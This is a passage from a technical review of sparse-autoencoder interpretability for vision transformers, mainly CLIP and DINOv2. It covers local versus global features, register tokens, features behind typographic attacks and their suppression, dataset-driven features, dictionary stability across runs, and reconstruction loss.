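*M*<sub>j,1</sub> and *M*<sub>j,2</sub> are feature *j*'s two maps for image *m*, each scaled to sum to one. For CLIP ViT-B/16, Ro and colleagues call a feature global if it scores above 0.14, which corresponds to an average move of about 2.6 patches.

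These invented features show how the score behaves on the 14-by-14 grid:

| Feature | What its activation does between the crops | Distance in patches | CDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dog's nose | stays on the nose | 0 | 0 |
| left half of the frame | gains one column | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| one row of the frame | moves one row down | 1 | 0.05 |
| one patch of the frame | moves one diagonal step | 1.4 | 0.08 |
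| half nose, half high-norm token | half stays, half jumps five patches | 2.5 | 0.136 |
| high-norm token | jumps five patches | 5 | 0.27 |

When the crop shifts, a feature that always fires at row 7, column 7 of the crop lands one row lower and one column further right on the picture's content. That is a distance of √2, and dividing it by 13√2 gives 1/13, or about 0.08, so the feature counts as local even though it fires regardless of what the patch shows. An Elsewhere feature would probably count as local too. It covers most of the background in both crops, so its map would hardly change, even though it depends on an animal in another part of the image.

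A low CDS therefore means only that a feature's map stays roughly in place. Most low-scoring features may well describe what is in their patch, but the label "local" also covers position detectors and features that are spread evenly over a large area. A larger shift would help separate out the position detectors. With a shift of three patches, the one-patch detector would move 3√2 on a shared grid of 11 by 11 and score 3/11, or 0.27, while the nose feature would stay at 0. Ro and colleagues tried shifts of one to six patches, but on the attention maps of one CLIP model, not on individual features. At every shift, attention to high-norm tokens moved much further than attention to the others.

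### Local and global features in CLIP

Ro and colleagues trained dictionaries on patch tokens from the last layer of three CLIP models. In each model, most features formed a peak at low scores, with smaller peaks at higher scores, and they placed the cut-off between them. In CLIP ViT-B/16, 7,247 of 24,576 features (29%) were high-CDS. The share was 15% in ViT-L/14 and 32% in the same model at a higher input resolution (336 pixels). The cut-offs were 0.14, 0.20 and 0.13 respectively, so the shares aren't strictly comparable.

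The two groups respond to different tokens. The table gives each group's average activation:

| Model | Token | High-CDS features | Low-CDS features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ordinary | 1.7 | 31.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | high-norm | 83.5 | 10.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | ordinary | 2.7 | 52.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | high-norm | 171.6 | 25.4 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | ordinary | 8.9 | 50.9 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | high-norm | 173.7 | 89.3 |

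Some of this follows from how the score works, since a feature that fires on tokens whose positions shift must have a map that shifts too. But the score could also have picked up many unstable features on ordinary tokens, and the total activation of unstable features on those tokens is tiny. Most of the instability in these dictionaries probably comes from high-norm tokens.

Only a few features account for most of a high-norm token. In ViT-B/16, high-norm tokens had 13 active features on average, and the dictionary left 2% of their variance unexplained, compared with 30 features and 10% for all tokens. But these features are hard to name. In the examples that Ro and colleagues show, low-CDS features activate on a particular object or attribute, while high-CDS features have diffuse maps and their top images are often less consistent.

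To see what each group contributes, the researchers subtracted its part of the reconstruction from every patch token, then trained linear readouts on what was left for ImageNet classification, segmentation and depth estimation. Higher percentages are better for classification and segmentation, and lower error is better for depth.

| Model | Features removed | Classification (%) | Segmentation (%) | Depth error |
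|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 74.8 | 25.9 | 0.884 |
| ViT-B/16 | high-CDS | 75.5 | 26.0 | 0.862 |
| ViT-B/16 | low-CDS | 64.9 | 11.7 | 0.948 |
| ViT-L/14 | none | 80.8 | 26.7 | 0.803 |
| ViT-L/14 | high-CDS | 81.3 | 26.4 | 0.799 |
| ViT-L/14 | low-CDS | 78.3 | 13.9 | 0.888 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | none | 80.7 | 24.9 | 0.806 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | high-CDS | 82.1 | 24.0 | 0.789 |
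| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | low-CDS | 82.9 | 15.5 | 0.883 |

The clearest result is in segmentation, where removing the low-CDS features lowered scores by 9 to 14 points and removing the high-CDS ones lowered them by less than one. The same pattern held for DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and DeiT III, so the low-CDS features do seem to carry the detail about what is where. However, the groups differ in size, and ordinary tokens consist almost entirely of low-CDS features, so removing that group takes away far more of the signal. Removing an equally large random set would have been a useful comparison.

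It's more surprising that classification improved without the high-CDS features, since high-norm tokens hold so much information about the whole image. But the classifier's input was the average of all the patch tokens, which already combines plenty of local evidence. A few very long vectors may also have dominated that average. The depth test is weak evidence about global features, because the readout also received the unmodified class token with every patch.

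The 336-pixel model doesn't fit the simple division of labour. Removing its low-CDS features raised classification accuracy from 80.7% to 82.9%, the best of the three results. Ro and colleagues suggest that global features become more useful for classification as models or input resolutions grow. In the other three families of encoders, removing low-CDS features still lowered accuracy, though by less in larger models.

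The split is also less clean in this model. Its low-CDS features are strongly active on high-norm tokens, and many background patches have raised vector lengths, which the researchers attribute to low-CDS features for backgrounds. Removing such features may simply have taken irrelevant information out of the average. The remaining tokens also still contain the 12% of the variance that the dictionary couldn't reconstruct, so the 82.9% can't be attributed to the high-CDS features alone.

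### Dictionaries trained on register tokens

With registers, researchers can look for whole-image features without first finding high-norm patches. The DINOv2 dictionary that Fel and colleagues trained has hundreds of features that fire only on registers, but just one that fires only on the class token. That feature fires in every image, and they link it to the class token's position vector, so it seems to mark which token is the class token.

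Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, trained separate dictionaries on different kinds of token from layer 8 of the smallest published DINOv2. They used four training regimes, two for the standard network and two for the version with registers. They then set the five most active features of each dictionary to zero and measured how much this changed the network's later patch tokens, as a drop in cosine similarity. For comparison, they did the same with the five least active features.

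| Regime | Network | Tokens used for training | Drop, top five | Drop, bottom five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base full | standard | all | 0.65% | 0.30% |
| Outlier only | standard | the longest 2.37% of patch tokens | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| Register full | with registers | all | 7.86% | 7.39% |
| Register only | with registers | registers | 48.17% | 47.05% |

The register-full dictionary explained the most variance, 80.9%. Cosine similarity between the tokens and their reconstructions was highest for the base-full dictionary and only about 0.63 for the two specialised ones. At that similarity, a reconstruction can account for at most 0.63², or about 40%, of a token's squared length, so the specialised dictionaries miss more than half of it. Nearly all their features were alive.

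Varma and colleagues named each feature by giving its nine strongest patches to Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google, and asking for a description. Register features were described as high-level categories, and outlier features as background and texture. The researchers call the high-norm tokens a "texture sink" that stores structural information so that it doesn't interfere with the rest. As a cross-check, they projected the activations into CLIP's space and found a similar grouping.

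This contradicts the earlier finding that high-norm tokens hold little about their own patch, and the earlier evidence is stronger. A caption of a patch describes the pixels there. If a token on a blank wall stores the type of an aircraft, the caption will still describe the wall. The captions therefore show where the outlier features fire, which was already known, but not what they represent. Registers have no patch, so it's unclear whether the pictures used to name their features are comparable.

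It is also unclear whether the small DINOv2 has unusually long tokens at all. Darcet and colleagues and Baxevanakis and colleagues both found none at its output, and a classifier trained on its longest tokens did barely better than one trained on ordinary tokens (57.0% against 55.6% on ImageNet). Some may exist at layer 8, since Ro and colleagues found them in the second-to-last layer of the Base-size DINOv2, even though its output appears to have none. But Varma and colleagues selected the longest 2.37% of patch tokens, and this procedure would select that share even if none of them stood out.

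They take the gap between 48.17% and 0.31% as evidence that register features are about 150 times as important to the network as outlier features. But the bottom-five column is evidence against attributing the gap to particular features, because removing the least active ones did nearly as much damage. This may be partly because the dictionaries allow only six active features per token. If the bottom five come from those six, the top five and bottom five share at least four features. Replacing a register with a poor reconstruction could also do much of the damage before any feature is removed. Comparing against the reconstruction with no features removed would show how much.

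Varma and colleagues also replaced whole registers with their average values. Replacing one of the four lowered the patch tokens' cosine similarity with their original values by only about 0.01, but replacing two lowered it by about 0.50 and brought back bright spots in the attention maps. They conclude that the damage depends mainly on how much of the register system still works, and less on what the removed features mean.

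## Do the dictionaries contain features for written words?

CLIP's dictionaries contain features for writing in general, and many that respond more strongly to a particular word. Researchers can test for these features by printing a word on a photograph and comparing the two versions. This makes writing easier to study than the features of register and high-norm tokens, which are hard to name partly because nobody can add or remove "information about the whole image" at will.

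"Writing" here means letters visible in the picture, which the image encoder has to recognise from pixels. The text-only features that Papadimitriou and colleagues found respond instead to captions, which pass through CLIP's text encoder.

### The Spider-Man neuron

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it could read, before anyone had trained a dictionary on it. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined single neurons in a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder. OpenAI's summary of the work, *multimodal neurons*, describes a "Spider-Man" neuron that responds to a picture of a spider, to the written word "spider", and to the comic-book hero in costume or in a drawing. The researchers compared it to the "Halle Berry" neuron found in the human brain, which responds to photographs and sketches of the actress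 and to her written name, but not to other names.

Such a neuron makes the model easy to fool, because later steps receive the same signal from a spider as from the word "spider". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes another neuron that responds both to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". Activating it made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank, an example of what the researchers called a typographic attack. When they printed the word "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. Photographs of handwritten words often worked too.

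CLIP probably learned to read because it was trained to match images with their captions. Captions often repeat the name on a shop sign, book cover or product, so recognising the letters helps. This ability can cause harm. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) added written labels to skin photographs and lowered the accuracy of a CLIP-based melanoma detector by up to 22 percentage points.

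### Writing, concepts and words

A feature that is active on a photograph of a tiger with a caption printed across it could be responding to several things, and each would take a different test to identify.

| Kind of feature | Responds to | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Writing feature | any letters, whatever they spell | stays active when the letters are scrambled |
| Concept feature | a thing and its written name | is active on a tiger without writing, and on the word "tiger" without a tiger |
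| Word feature | one word, language or script | is active on the word "tiger", but not on tigers or on other words |

The Spider-Man neuron is the standard example of a concept feature. Among sparse features, the clearest examples are in Sparse CLIP. Qin and colleagues found a "dog" and a "cat" feature there whose top images include realistic photographs, abstract logos and pictures of text. They drew these images from 80,000 web pictures, which probably made the response to text easier to see, because ImageNet has few pictures that show only the word "dog". On ImageNet, the same feature might look like an ordinary object feature. A dictionary of ordinary CLIP may not contain the same features.

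The tennis feature might respond to written words, since the image generated for it contains the letters "ATP". The evidence for features tied to a language is weaker, because the Italy feature probably responds to Italian things in general and not only to Italian writing.

### Switching off 495 features

Joseph and colleagues looked for the features behind typographic attacks in the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/32. They made a copy of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a word added to every picture.

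1. As in their background test, they kept the features that were more active on average on one set, here the pictures with words, by more than a threshold τ.
2. They added every feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above λ with a feature from the first step, to catch related features that the averages had missed.

After trying many values on validation data, they chose τ = 1 and λ = 0.2, which selected 495 of the 49,152 features, about 1%. They then switched these features off and tested CLIP on three sets of pictures in which a written word contradicts the object. The set sizes in the table come from *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which used the same benchmarks.

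| Benchmark | Pictures | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Extra correct pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 1,000 | 66% | 72% | about 60 |
| PAINT | 110 | 63% | 67% | about 4 |
| Materzyńska and colleagues' set | 171 | 54% | 79% | about 43 |

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 points. The gains on RTA-100 and on Materzyńska and colleagues' set are too large to be luck, but the gain on PAINT amounts to about four pictures. Joseph and colleagues also report beating the best existing defence on PAINT, by 67% to 66%, a difference of one picture.

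The result shows that these 495 features together carry part of the influence of added words, and that CLIP barely needs them to recognise objects. It is much weaker evidence about what each feature means. The top images that Joseph and colleagues show for the group do contain writing, but the search favours features that respond to any writing over features for particular words. Suppose the added words are spread evenly over the 100 class names. A feature with an activation of 10 on "tiger" and 0 on everything else raises the average by only 10/100 = 0.1, far below the threshold of 1. A feature with an activation of 2 on any letters passes easily.

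The search would miss most concept features for the same reason. A "tiger" feature fires on real tigers in both copies of the dataset, and the written word adds to its activation in only one picture in a hundred. That may be why the attacks still partly work after the 495 features are switched off. If a written "tiger" and a real one activate the same feature, switching it off would also damage CLIP's recognition of tigers.

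The similarity step may bring in some word and concept features, but also features that have little to do with writing. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.2 are 78 degrees apart. That is far closer than random directions in 768 dimensions usually are, but each accounts for only 4% (0.2²) of the other's squared length.

### How words reach the class token

Joseph and colleagues studied only the last layer. Hufe and colleagues tested where written words enter the class token in five OpenCLIP models of different sizes. They printed a wrong class name at a random place on each ImageNet-100 picture, then trained two linear classifiers on the class token at every layer, one to predict the object and the other to predict the printed word.

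The object classifier improved gradually with depth. The word classifier did badly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99% accuracy at the last layer in every model. A dictionary of early class tokens is therefore unlikely to contain features for particular words. The test covered only the class token, so the patch tokens may represent letters earlier.

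The classifiers improved after attention steps and tended to get worse after the MLPs, so Hufe and colleagues looked for the source of the improvement in the attention heads. Each attention step has several heads that work in parallel with their own weights. They added text to the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photographs and measured the share of the class token's attention to patches that went to those rows. A few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the network, and the word classifier began to improve rapidly only after those heads.

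Switching off some of these heads, at most 10.1% of the total, raised accuracy on the attacked ImageNet-100 pictures by up to 22 points and lowered it on the ordinary ones by less than one point. In the Base-size model, accuracy on Materzyńska and colleagues' dataset rose from 54% to 85%.

The highest-scoring head in the Base-size model, head 5 of layer 6, behaves much like a detector for writing. When a picture contains added text, the head directs more of the class token's attention to the patches and less to the class token itself. Unaltered ImageNet-100 pictures also split into two groups by how much attention goes to the patches, and Hufe and colleagues found incidental text, such as watermarks and copyright tags, in the high group. So the head also responds to writing that wasn't added as an attack, and ImageNet contains enough of this writing for a dictionary to learn features for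 it.

### Dictionaries for single attention heads

An attention head can attend strongly to letters without its output encoding what they spell. Liu and colleagues therefore trained dictionaries on the outputs of attention heads in the last fifth of the layers of five OpenCLIP models. Each head has its own encoder, so every feature belongs to a single head, and a shared decoder predicts what the whole attention step adds to the residual stream.

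To score the features, they shrank each picture slightly and printed text in the strip this left along one edge. For each feature, they used gradients to estimate how much attention to each patch raises its activation. If *T* is the average over the patches with text and *R* the average over the other patches, the feature's text score is

$$\mathrm{nTAS} = \frac{T}{T + R}$$

A score of 0.5 means patches with and without text matter equally, and a score near 1 means the activation depends almost entirely on text. Liu and colleagues' examples from the ViT-B/16 include two features with a score of 0.92, and their examples from the largest model reach 0.99. The top images for such features show product labels, book typography, stock-photo watermarks and engraved plaques, and have little else in common. The images that activate the two ViT-B/16 features have an average CLIP similarity of 0.23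 and 0.27, compared with 0.70 and 0.72 for two object features from the same layer. Liu and colleagues picked the text examples from the top of the ranking, so typical features are probably less clear-cut.

They also tested whether the letters have to spell anything, by replacing the words in the strip with scrambled letters, a texture, a solid rectangle or a blank border. For each version, they ranked the heads by text score. The table shows how well each ranking predicts which heads, when switched off one at a time, most improve CLIP's resistance to typographic attacks (measured by rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no correlation).

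| Contents of the strip | ViT-B/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| real words | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| scrambled letters | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| texture | 0.37 | 0.18 or less |
| solid rectangle or blank border | about 0.55 | 0.18 or less |

Scrambled letters worked at least as well as real words, so these heads respond to the form of writing, whether or not it is readable. In the larger model, the heads respond only to something that looks like letters. In the ViT-B/16, a blank border did nearly as well as words, so some of its "text" heads may respond to any strip along the edge. Joseph and colleagues' 495 features come from a model of the same size. Joseph and colleagues compared pictures with a word to pictures with nothing added, so some of the features could be responding to the overlay rather than to writing.

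The features within the heads respond more specifically than the heads themselves. Liu and colleagues printed 100 different words across 2,500 pictures and looked at the ten images that most strongly activated each feature that fires on text. In the last layer of the ViT-B/16, 69% of these features had the same word on at least five of the ten images. In six late layers of the ViT-H/14, between 49% and 78% did. If the words had no effect, fewer than one feature in 100,000 would do this. Many features that seem to respond to writing in general may therefore favour one word, which is hard to see in ordinary photographs because the same word seldom appears twice.

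The test can't separate word features from concept features, because it doesn't check whether a feature that favours the word "tiger" also responds to pictures of tigers. At least one feature seems to respond to spelling more than meaning. Its top images contain the words "Tamron" (a maker of camera lenses) and "Tabor", which look alike but are unrelated in meaning.

A failed experiment also suggests that the heads hold many separate word features. Liu and colleagues tried to find the text in a picture using one average direction per head. This method scored between 0.37 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while probes based on individual features scored between 0.74 and 0.92. The researchers say the method failed because features for different words cancel out in the average.

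Word features can also get misleadingly high scores on Clarity, the measure Qin and colleagues used, which rates a feature by the CLIP similarity of the images that activate it. CLIP places pictures with the same printed word close together, whatever else they show, so a feature for one word can look like a coherent visual concept. When Liu and colleagues printed only five different words on the pictures, Clarity scores became almost useless for finding text heads in the ViT-B/16 (the rank correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.17). Measuring the similarity of the same images with DINOv2 instead gave a correlation of 0.59. Shared words apparently don't bring pictures closer together in DINOv2, as one would expect of an encoder trained without captions.

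Liu and colleagues switched off the heads with high text scores by stopping them from passing information from the patches to the class token. Averaged over the five models, accuracy on Materzyńska and colleagues' set rose from 45.6% to 75.8%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 81.5% to 81.1%. CLIP also became less likely to choose the printed word. A gradient-based ranking that used no dictionary predicted the effect of switching off a head slightly better, so the dictionaries weren't essential for finding the heads. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much switching off these heads reduces CLIP's ability to read signs and labels when the task calls for it.

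## Which features come from the dataset or the dictionary and not from the encoder?

Features that respond to writing often have stock-photo watermarks among their top images. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also gives watermarks as an example of a feature, along with ripples, V shapes and hands. A feature can appear to track watermarks for several reasons. ImageNet contains watermarked photographs, so they can turn up among the top images of a feature that tracks something else. The encoder may have learned to use watermarks as a clue to what a picture shows. Or the dictionary may have an entry for watermarks after one training run and none after the next. The top images could look the same in all of these cases.

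### Ambulances, bridges and dogs

Several of the top images for Fry's Italy feature show ambulances, which he calls a by-product of ImageNet. ImageNet has an ambulance class, with about 1,300 training photographs, but no class for Italy. Italian things appear by accident, as lettering or background in pictures collected for another reason, such as a photograph of an ambulance with Italian writing on its side. On holiday photographs, the same feature would probably pick out churches, squares and restaurants. The bridges in his Harry Potter grid may have a similar explanation. ImageNet has classes for viaducts and suspension bridges but none for films, and a train on a stone viaduct is about the closest thing it has to a scene from the series.

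In these examples, ImageNet affects which images people see for the feature, though it may not have shaped the feature itself. Someone who saw mostly ambulances might name it "emergency vehicles", which would not fit the feature on any other image collection.

ImageNet can also shape the features, because the dictionary is trained on ImageNet pictures. The 118 dog classes make up nearly 12% of the training set, or about 150,000 photographs. The loss counts every picture equally, so an entry for muzzles can reduce the error on all of the dog photographs, while an entry for accordions helps on only about 1,300 pictures. The 400 million web images used to train CLIP surely contain a different mix of subjects, so the number of dog features in a dictionary reflects ImageNet at least as much as it reflects CLIP.

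Watermarks are harder to classify. CLIP can recognise text in images, so the ".it" address on the dog photograph in the Italy grid may well activate the feature. But the photograph could also activate it for a reason that a viewer doesn't notice, and Fry reports no test on a copy without the watermark. The annotation study names its watermark features without testing whether the encoders use them to recognise anything.

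### A dataset with ten classes

If the pictures come from only a few classes, features can look much like class labels. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, fine-tuned two classifiers, a convolutional ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16, on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet that includes churches, golf balls and petrol pumps. Flovik then trained a dictionary with an L1 penalty on the vector that enters the final classification layer, which in the ViT is the class token. To find the features that belong to class *k*, Flovik averaged the activations *z* over the class's pictures *C*<sub>k</sub>:

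$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{n \in C_k} z_n$$

The features with the largest averages, positive or negative, are the class's main features. (Activations in this dictionary can be negative.)

In the ResNet, a single feature dominated each class. On a photograph of a golf ball, the strongest feature covered the whole ball, and weaker ones covered its dimpled surface and parts of the club. When Flovik changed the classifier's weights to suppress the church feature, accuracy on churches fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on the other classes barely changed. The ViT gave similar results. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the ResNet's dictionary still had dominant features, but classes shared more of them.

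With only ten classes, one feature per class can account for much of the reconstruction, so this structure partly reflects the choice of pictures. But Flovik had also fine-tuned both encoders on the same ten classes, which pushed the last layer to separate them before any dictionary was trained. Moving to CIFAR-100 changed the training data for both the encoder and the dictionary, so the comparison can't show which matters more. Training a dictionary on Imagenette activations from an encoder that wasn't fine-tuned on those pictures would help separate these effects. Flovik also suggests that a simple L1 dictionary may be too limited for more varied data, which would make the type of dictionary a third possible cause.

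### Graffiti and freight cars

Some regularities in the training pictures end up in the encoder itself. In the supervised ViT, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traced the "freight car" feature in layer 10 to three features in layer 9, for containers, wheels and graffiti. Graffiti is not part of a freight car, but many freight cars in ImageNet have it, so the classifier learned to treat it as evidence of one.

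The graffiti feature fires on graffiti, and its top images would look fine to any rater. The problem is the feature's connection to the class, which researchers can see only by tracing the prediction or changing the feature. The table compares their test, which switched off one misleading feature for each of seven classes, with SpuFix, an existing method that searches all of a class's training images for misleading cues.

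| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Telling the object from the cue alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| Seven features switched off | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

The last column is the chance that a real example of the class scores higher than a picture with only the cue. The researchers treat SpuFix as an upper bound. Tracing one photograph per class gave an improvement of 0.050, about four-fifths of SpuFix's 0.063. So each of these cues is concentrated enough in one feature that removing that feature has a large effect.

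A large loss on the seven classes would barely change the accuracy column, because they make up only 350 of the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set. A drop of 0.1 points is about 50 pictures. If those were all in the seven classes, accuracy on them would have fallen by about 14 points. The researchers also chose classes that earlier work had linked to misleading cues, and photographs that contained the cue, so the result doesn't show how many of the other 993 classes have the same problem.

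Flovik found a less obvious case in the ResNet, a feature that responds to tower-like shapes on both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, left churches almost unaffected, and slightly raised accuracy on chain saws. Flovik suggests that the network had learned to treat towers as evidence against chain saws. A network choosing among only ten classes can easily learn such a rule, even though nothing about chain saws requires it.

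### One picture, 6,458 features

Most of the entries in Fry's dictionary belong to the weak cluster and don't describe anything specific. Their encoder directions are nearly identical, so Fry concluded that the whole cluster represents a single feature. He found the clearest sign of this in a smaller dictionary with 16,384 entries. Pictures activated about 26 entries on average, but one activated 6,458, or 39%.

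If thousands of entries measure almost the same direction, one would expect most pictures to have too little of that direction to activate any of them, and a picture with an unusually large amount to activate thousands at once. The average number of active features can hide this. If one picture in a thousand behaved this way, those pictures would account for about 6.5 of the average of 26.

Fry first suspected that the dictionary was too large, but a dictionary a quarter of the size gave very similar results. He thinks the more likely cause is ImageNet, which has about a million pictures in 1,000 classes and is less varied than CLIP's training data. A fairly small number of features may be enough to reconstruct most of the class token on these pictures, which would explain why so many entries are idle. It doesn't explain why they point the same way, but the training method might. Fry used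 an auxiliary loss that pushes inactive entries to reconstruct the remaining error, which could drive many of them towards the same direction.

None of the features in Fry's larger dictionary was dead on a sample of 524,288 pictures. The dictionary would have looked healthy if judged by its number of dead features, because each near-copy fires occasionally.

The number of entries that stay alive also depends heavily on the type of dictionary. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) published two sets of dictionaries for the class token of CLIP ViT-B/32 in *Prisma*, an open-source toolkit for studying vision models. Each dictionary has 49,152 entries, and the table gives the percentage that stay alive in some of the layers.

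| Layer | L1 | TopK, *k* = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 | 46.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 6.8 |
| 6 | 29.5 | 28.8 |
| 8 | 82.1 | 93.8 |
| 11 | 100.0 | 98.0 |

Both columns rise with depth, as they did in the supervised DeiT-III, so that trend probably comes from the encoders. In layer 0, the TopK dictionary has eleven times as many live features as the L1 dictionary, but in layer 4 it has fewer than half as many. Both columns use the same CLIP model and images, so these gaps must come from the dictionaries and their training settings.

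### A second training run

A dictionary starts from random weights, so training it twice gives two different sets of features. To compare them, researchers pair each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that make the average cosine similarity as high as possible:

$$\mathrm{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{P} \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} d_i \cdot d'_{P(i)}$$

Here *c* is the number of features in each dictionary, *d*<sub>i</sub> and *d'*<sub>i</sub> are the features' directions in the two dictionaries (scaled to length one), and *P* is a way of pairing features across the dictionaries. Two dictionaries with the same features in a different order score 1.

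*Archetypal SAE* reports a stability of around 0.5 for TopK dictionaries of DINOv2, each trained on more than 250 million tokens, across four runs that differed only in the random seed. Changing 5% or 10% of the data gave a similar result. The researchers roughly interpret this to mean that half of the features return in the next run and the other half are new. But the average would also be 0.5 if every feature returned at an angle of 60 degrees to its old direction. An example in the paper falls between these two cases. The second most important feature for "rabbit" in one run had a closest match in another run with a cosine similarity of 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees.

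The five training runs by Papadimitriou and colleagues are better evidence that dictionaries divide into a stable part and an unstable one. Stability averaged 0.16 across all 4,096 features and 0.92 across the 512 most heavily used, which implies an average of about 0.05 for the other 3,584, or almost no match between runs. The 0.16 isn't directly comparable with the 0.5 for DINOv2, because the dictionaries differ in size, encoder and the kind of vector they reconstruct.

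The same researchers also changed the proportions of image and text embeddings in the training data. With more text, the dictionary learned more text-only features. The heavily used features stayed much the same, and similar ones appeared for images and for text whatever the proportions. The evidence is a map of CLIP's features, not a stability score, so it is hard to judge how much the heavily used features changed. Still, changing the seed or the data mainly affected rarely used features. Many of the features that make good anecdotes, such as the one for yaks, are rarely used.

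Repeated runs agree much more with the remedy in *Archetypal SAE*, which ties every feature's direction to a weighted average of cluster centres of real tokens. However, Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute that agreement to every run starting with the same cluster centres as its features. The dictionaries are therefore identical before training, and their agreement at the end may only mean that training didn't move them far apart.

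To test this, Brzozowski and Chung trained dictionaries on a small language model, Pythia-160m, and measured the distance (one minus the cosine similarity) from each feature to its nearest match in a second run. When both runs had the same initialization, the average distance was zero throughout. When they had different random initializations, the average distance after 50 million tokens had fallen to about 0.17 for an ordinary TopK dictionary but only to about 0.35 for the archetypal one. In this test, the archetypal remedy made independent runs converge more slowly.

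They also point out a problem with the similarity score that directly affects image encoders. Cluster centres of DINOv2 tokens have an average cosine similarity of 0.298 with one another because they all contain the average token, and subtracting it lowers the similarity to −0.001. Features that stay close to the average token will therefore get high similarity scores even when they represent different things. According to Brzozowski and Chung, the published code doesn't make this correction, although the paper describes a step that would.

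The features for barbers and for the shadows of dogs both come from an archetypal dictionary. They may well correspond to something in DINOv2, but their reappearance in runs that share a starting point is weak evidence that they do.

### A lower loss with the reconstruction

Fry replaced CLIP's class token with the dictionary's reconstruction and computed CLIP's own contrastive loss on ImageNet pictures, pairing each with the caption "A photo of a" followed by its label. The loss was lower than with the original token, even though the reconstruction had lost information, explaining only 86% of the variance. The loss fell below the original within the first 40,000 training tokens, one per picture, or about 3% of ImageNet.

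One of Fry's readers suggested an explanation, and Fry agreed. CLIP learned from a much broader set of pictures, so its class token contains a lot of information that helps match web images with captions but doesn't help choose among ImageNet labels. A dictionary trained on ImageNet learns the directions in which ImageNet pictures differ and drops much of the rest, which is mostly noise on ImageNet.

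This could lower the loss because CLIP scales embeddings to length one. Suppose 14% of an embedding's squared length is at right angles to every label. Dropping that part and scaling the remainder back to length one multiplies every similarity by 1/√0.86, or about 1.08. Similarities of 0.28 to the right label and 0.14 to a typical wrong one become 0.30 and 0.15. The wider gap lowers the loss, but the labels stay in the same order, so CLIP's predictions don't change.

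Joseph and colleagues found the same effect with their TopK dictionaries of the class token in the smaller CLIP ViT-B/32. The reconstruction barely changed the unmodified model's loss of 6.7622 up to layer 7, but lowered it to 6.7620 in layer 8, 6.7616 in layer 9, 6.7604 in layer 10 and 6.7578 in layer 11.

These changes are tiny, and the loss itself is strange. Random guessing among 1,000 classes gives log 1,000 = 6.908, so the unmodified CLIP appears to be barely better than chance, when in fact it classifies most ImageNet pictures correctly. The likely reason is that the calculation left out the factor of about 100 by which CLIP normally multiplies its similarities. Without it, the loss for a picture is approximately

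$$\mathcal{L} = -s_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{s_j} \approx \log 1000 - (s_y - \bar{s})$$

where *s*<sub>y</sub> is the similarity to the right label and *s̄* the average over all labels. If so, the figures mean that the average gap grew from 0.146 to 0.150 in layer 11. A change of 3% could come entirely from the scaling effect, without CLIP classifying a single additional picture correctly. Accuracy is a better test, and it fell by 3.4 points when Lim and colleagues put their PatchSAE reconstruction into a different CLIP model.

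Joseph and colleagues suggest that the dictionary may remove noise, but they don't identify the mechanism. The effect is also inconsistent. Their L1 dictionaries for the same class tokens didn't noticeably improve the loss in any layer, and in layer 11, where the dictionary explained 65% of the variance, the loss rose to 6.785. Whether dropping information helps therefore depends on which information the dictionary drops.

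The mismatch between web images and ImageNet can't be the whole explanation, because their dictionaries for DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, sometimes lowered the loss too. DINO was trained on ImageNet, so its tokens shouldn't contain much information about other kinds of pictures. The largest drop was from 1.885 to 1.869, in layer 7. Part of the benefit may come from removing variation that doesn't help predict the labels, whichever dataset the encoder learned it from.

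Measuring the loss on web images with their original captions would test the explanation for CLIP. The loss should rise if the dictionary drops information that CLIP needs for such images. Fry wanted to retrain on LAION-400M, a large web collection, but it was unavailable at the time.

### Another dataset, another seed, an edited picture

Researchers can separate the influence of the pictures, the encoder and the dictionary by changing one of them at a time. The table shows what to expect for three of the examples above.

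| Example and likely origin | Same dictionary, new pictures | New seed, same pictures | Edited picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulances in the Italy grid (ImageNet) | the ambulances disappear from the grid | the ambulances remain | the feature stays active when another Italian object replaces the ambulance |
| Graffiti as a clue to freight cars (encoder) | the clue still affects the prediction | the clue still affects the prediction | the "freight car" score falls when the graffiti is gone |
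| A rarely used feature (dictionary) | may still fire on the same subject | often has no match | may respond as its name suggests |

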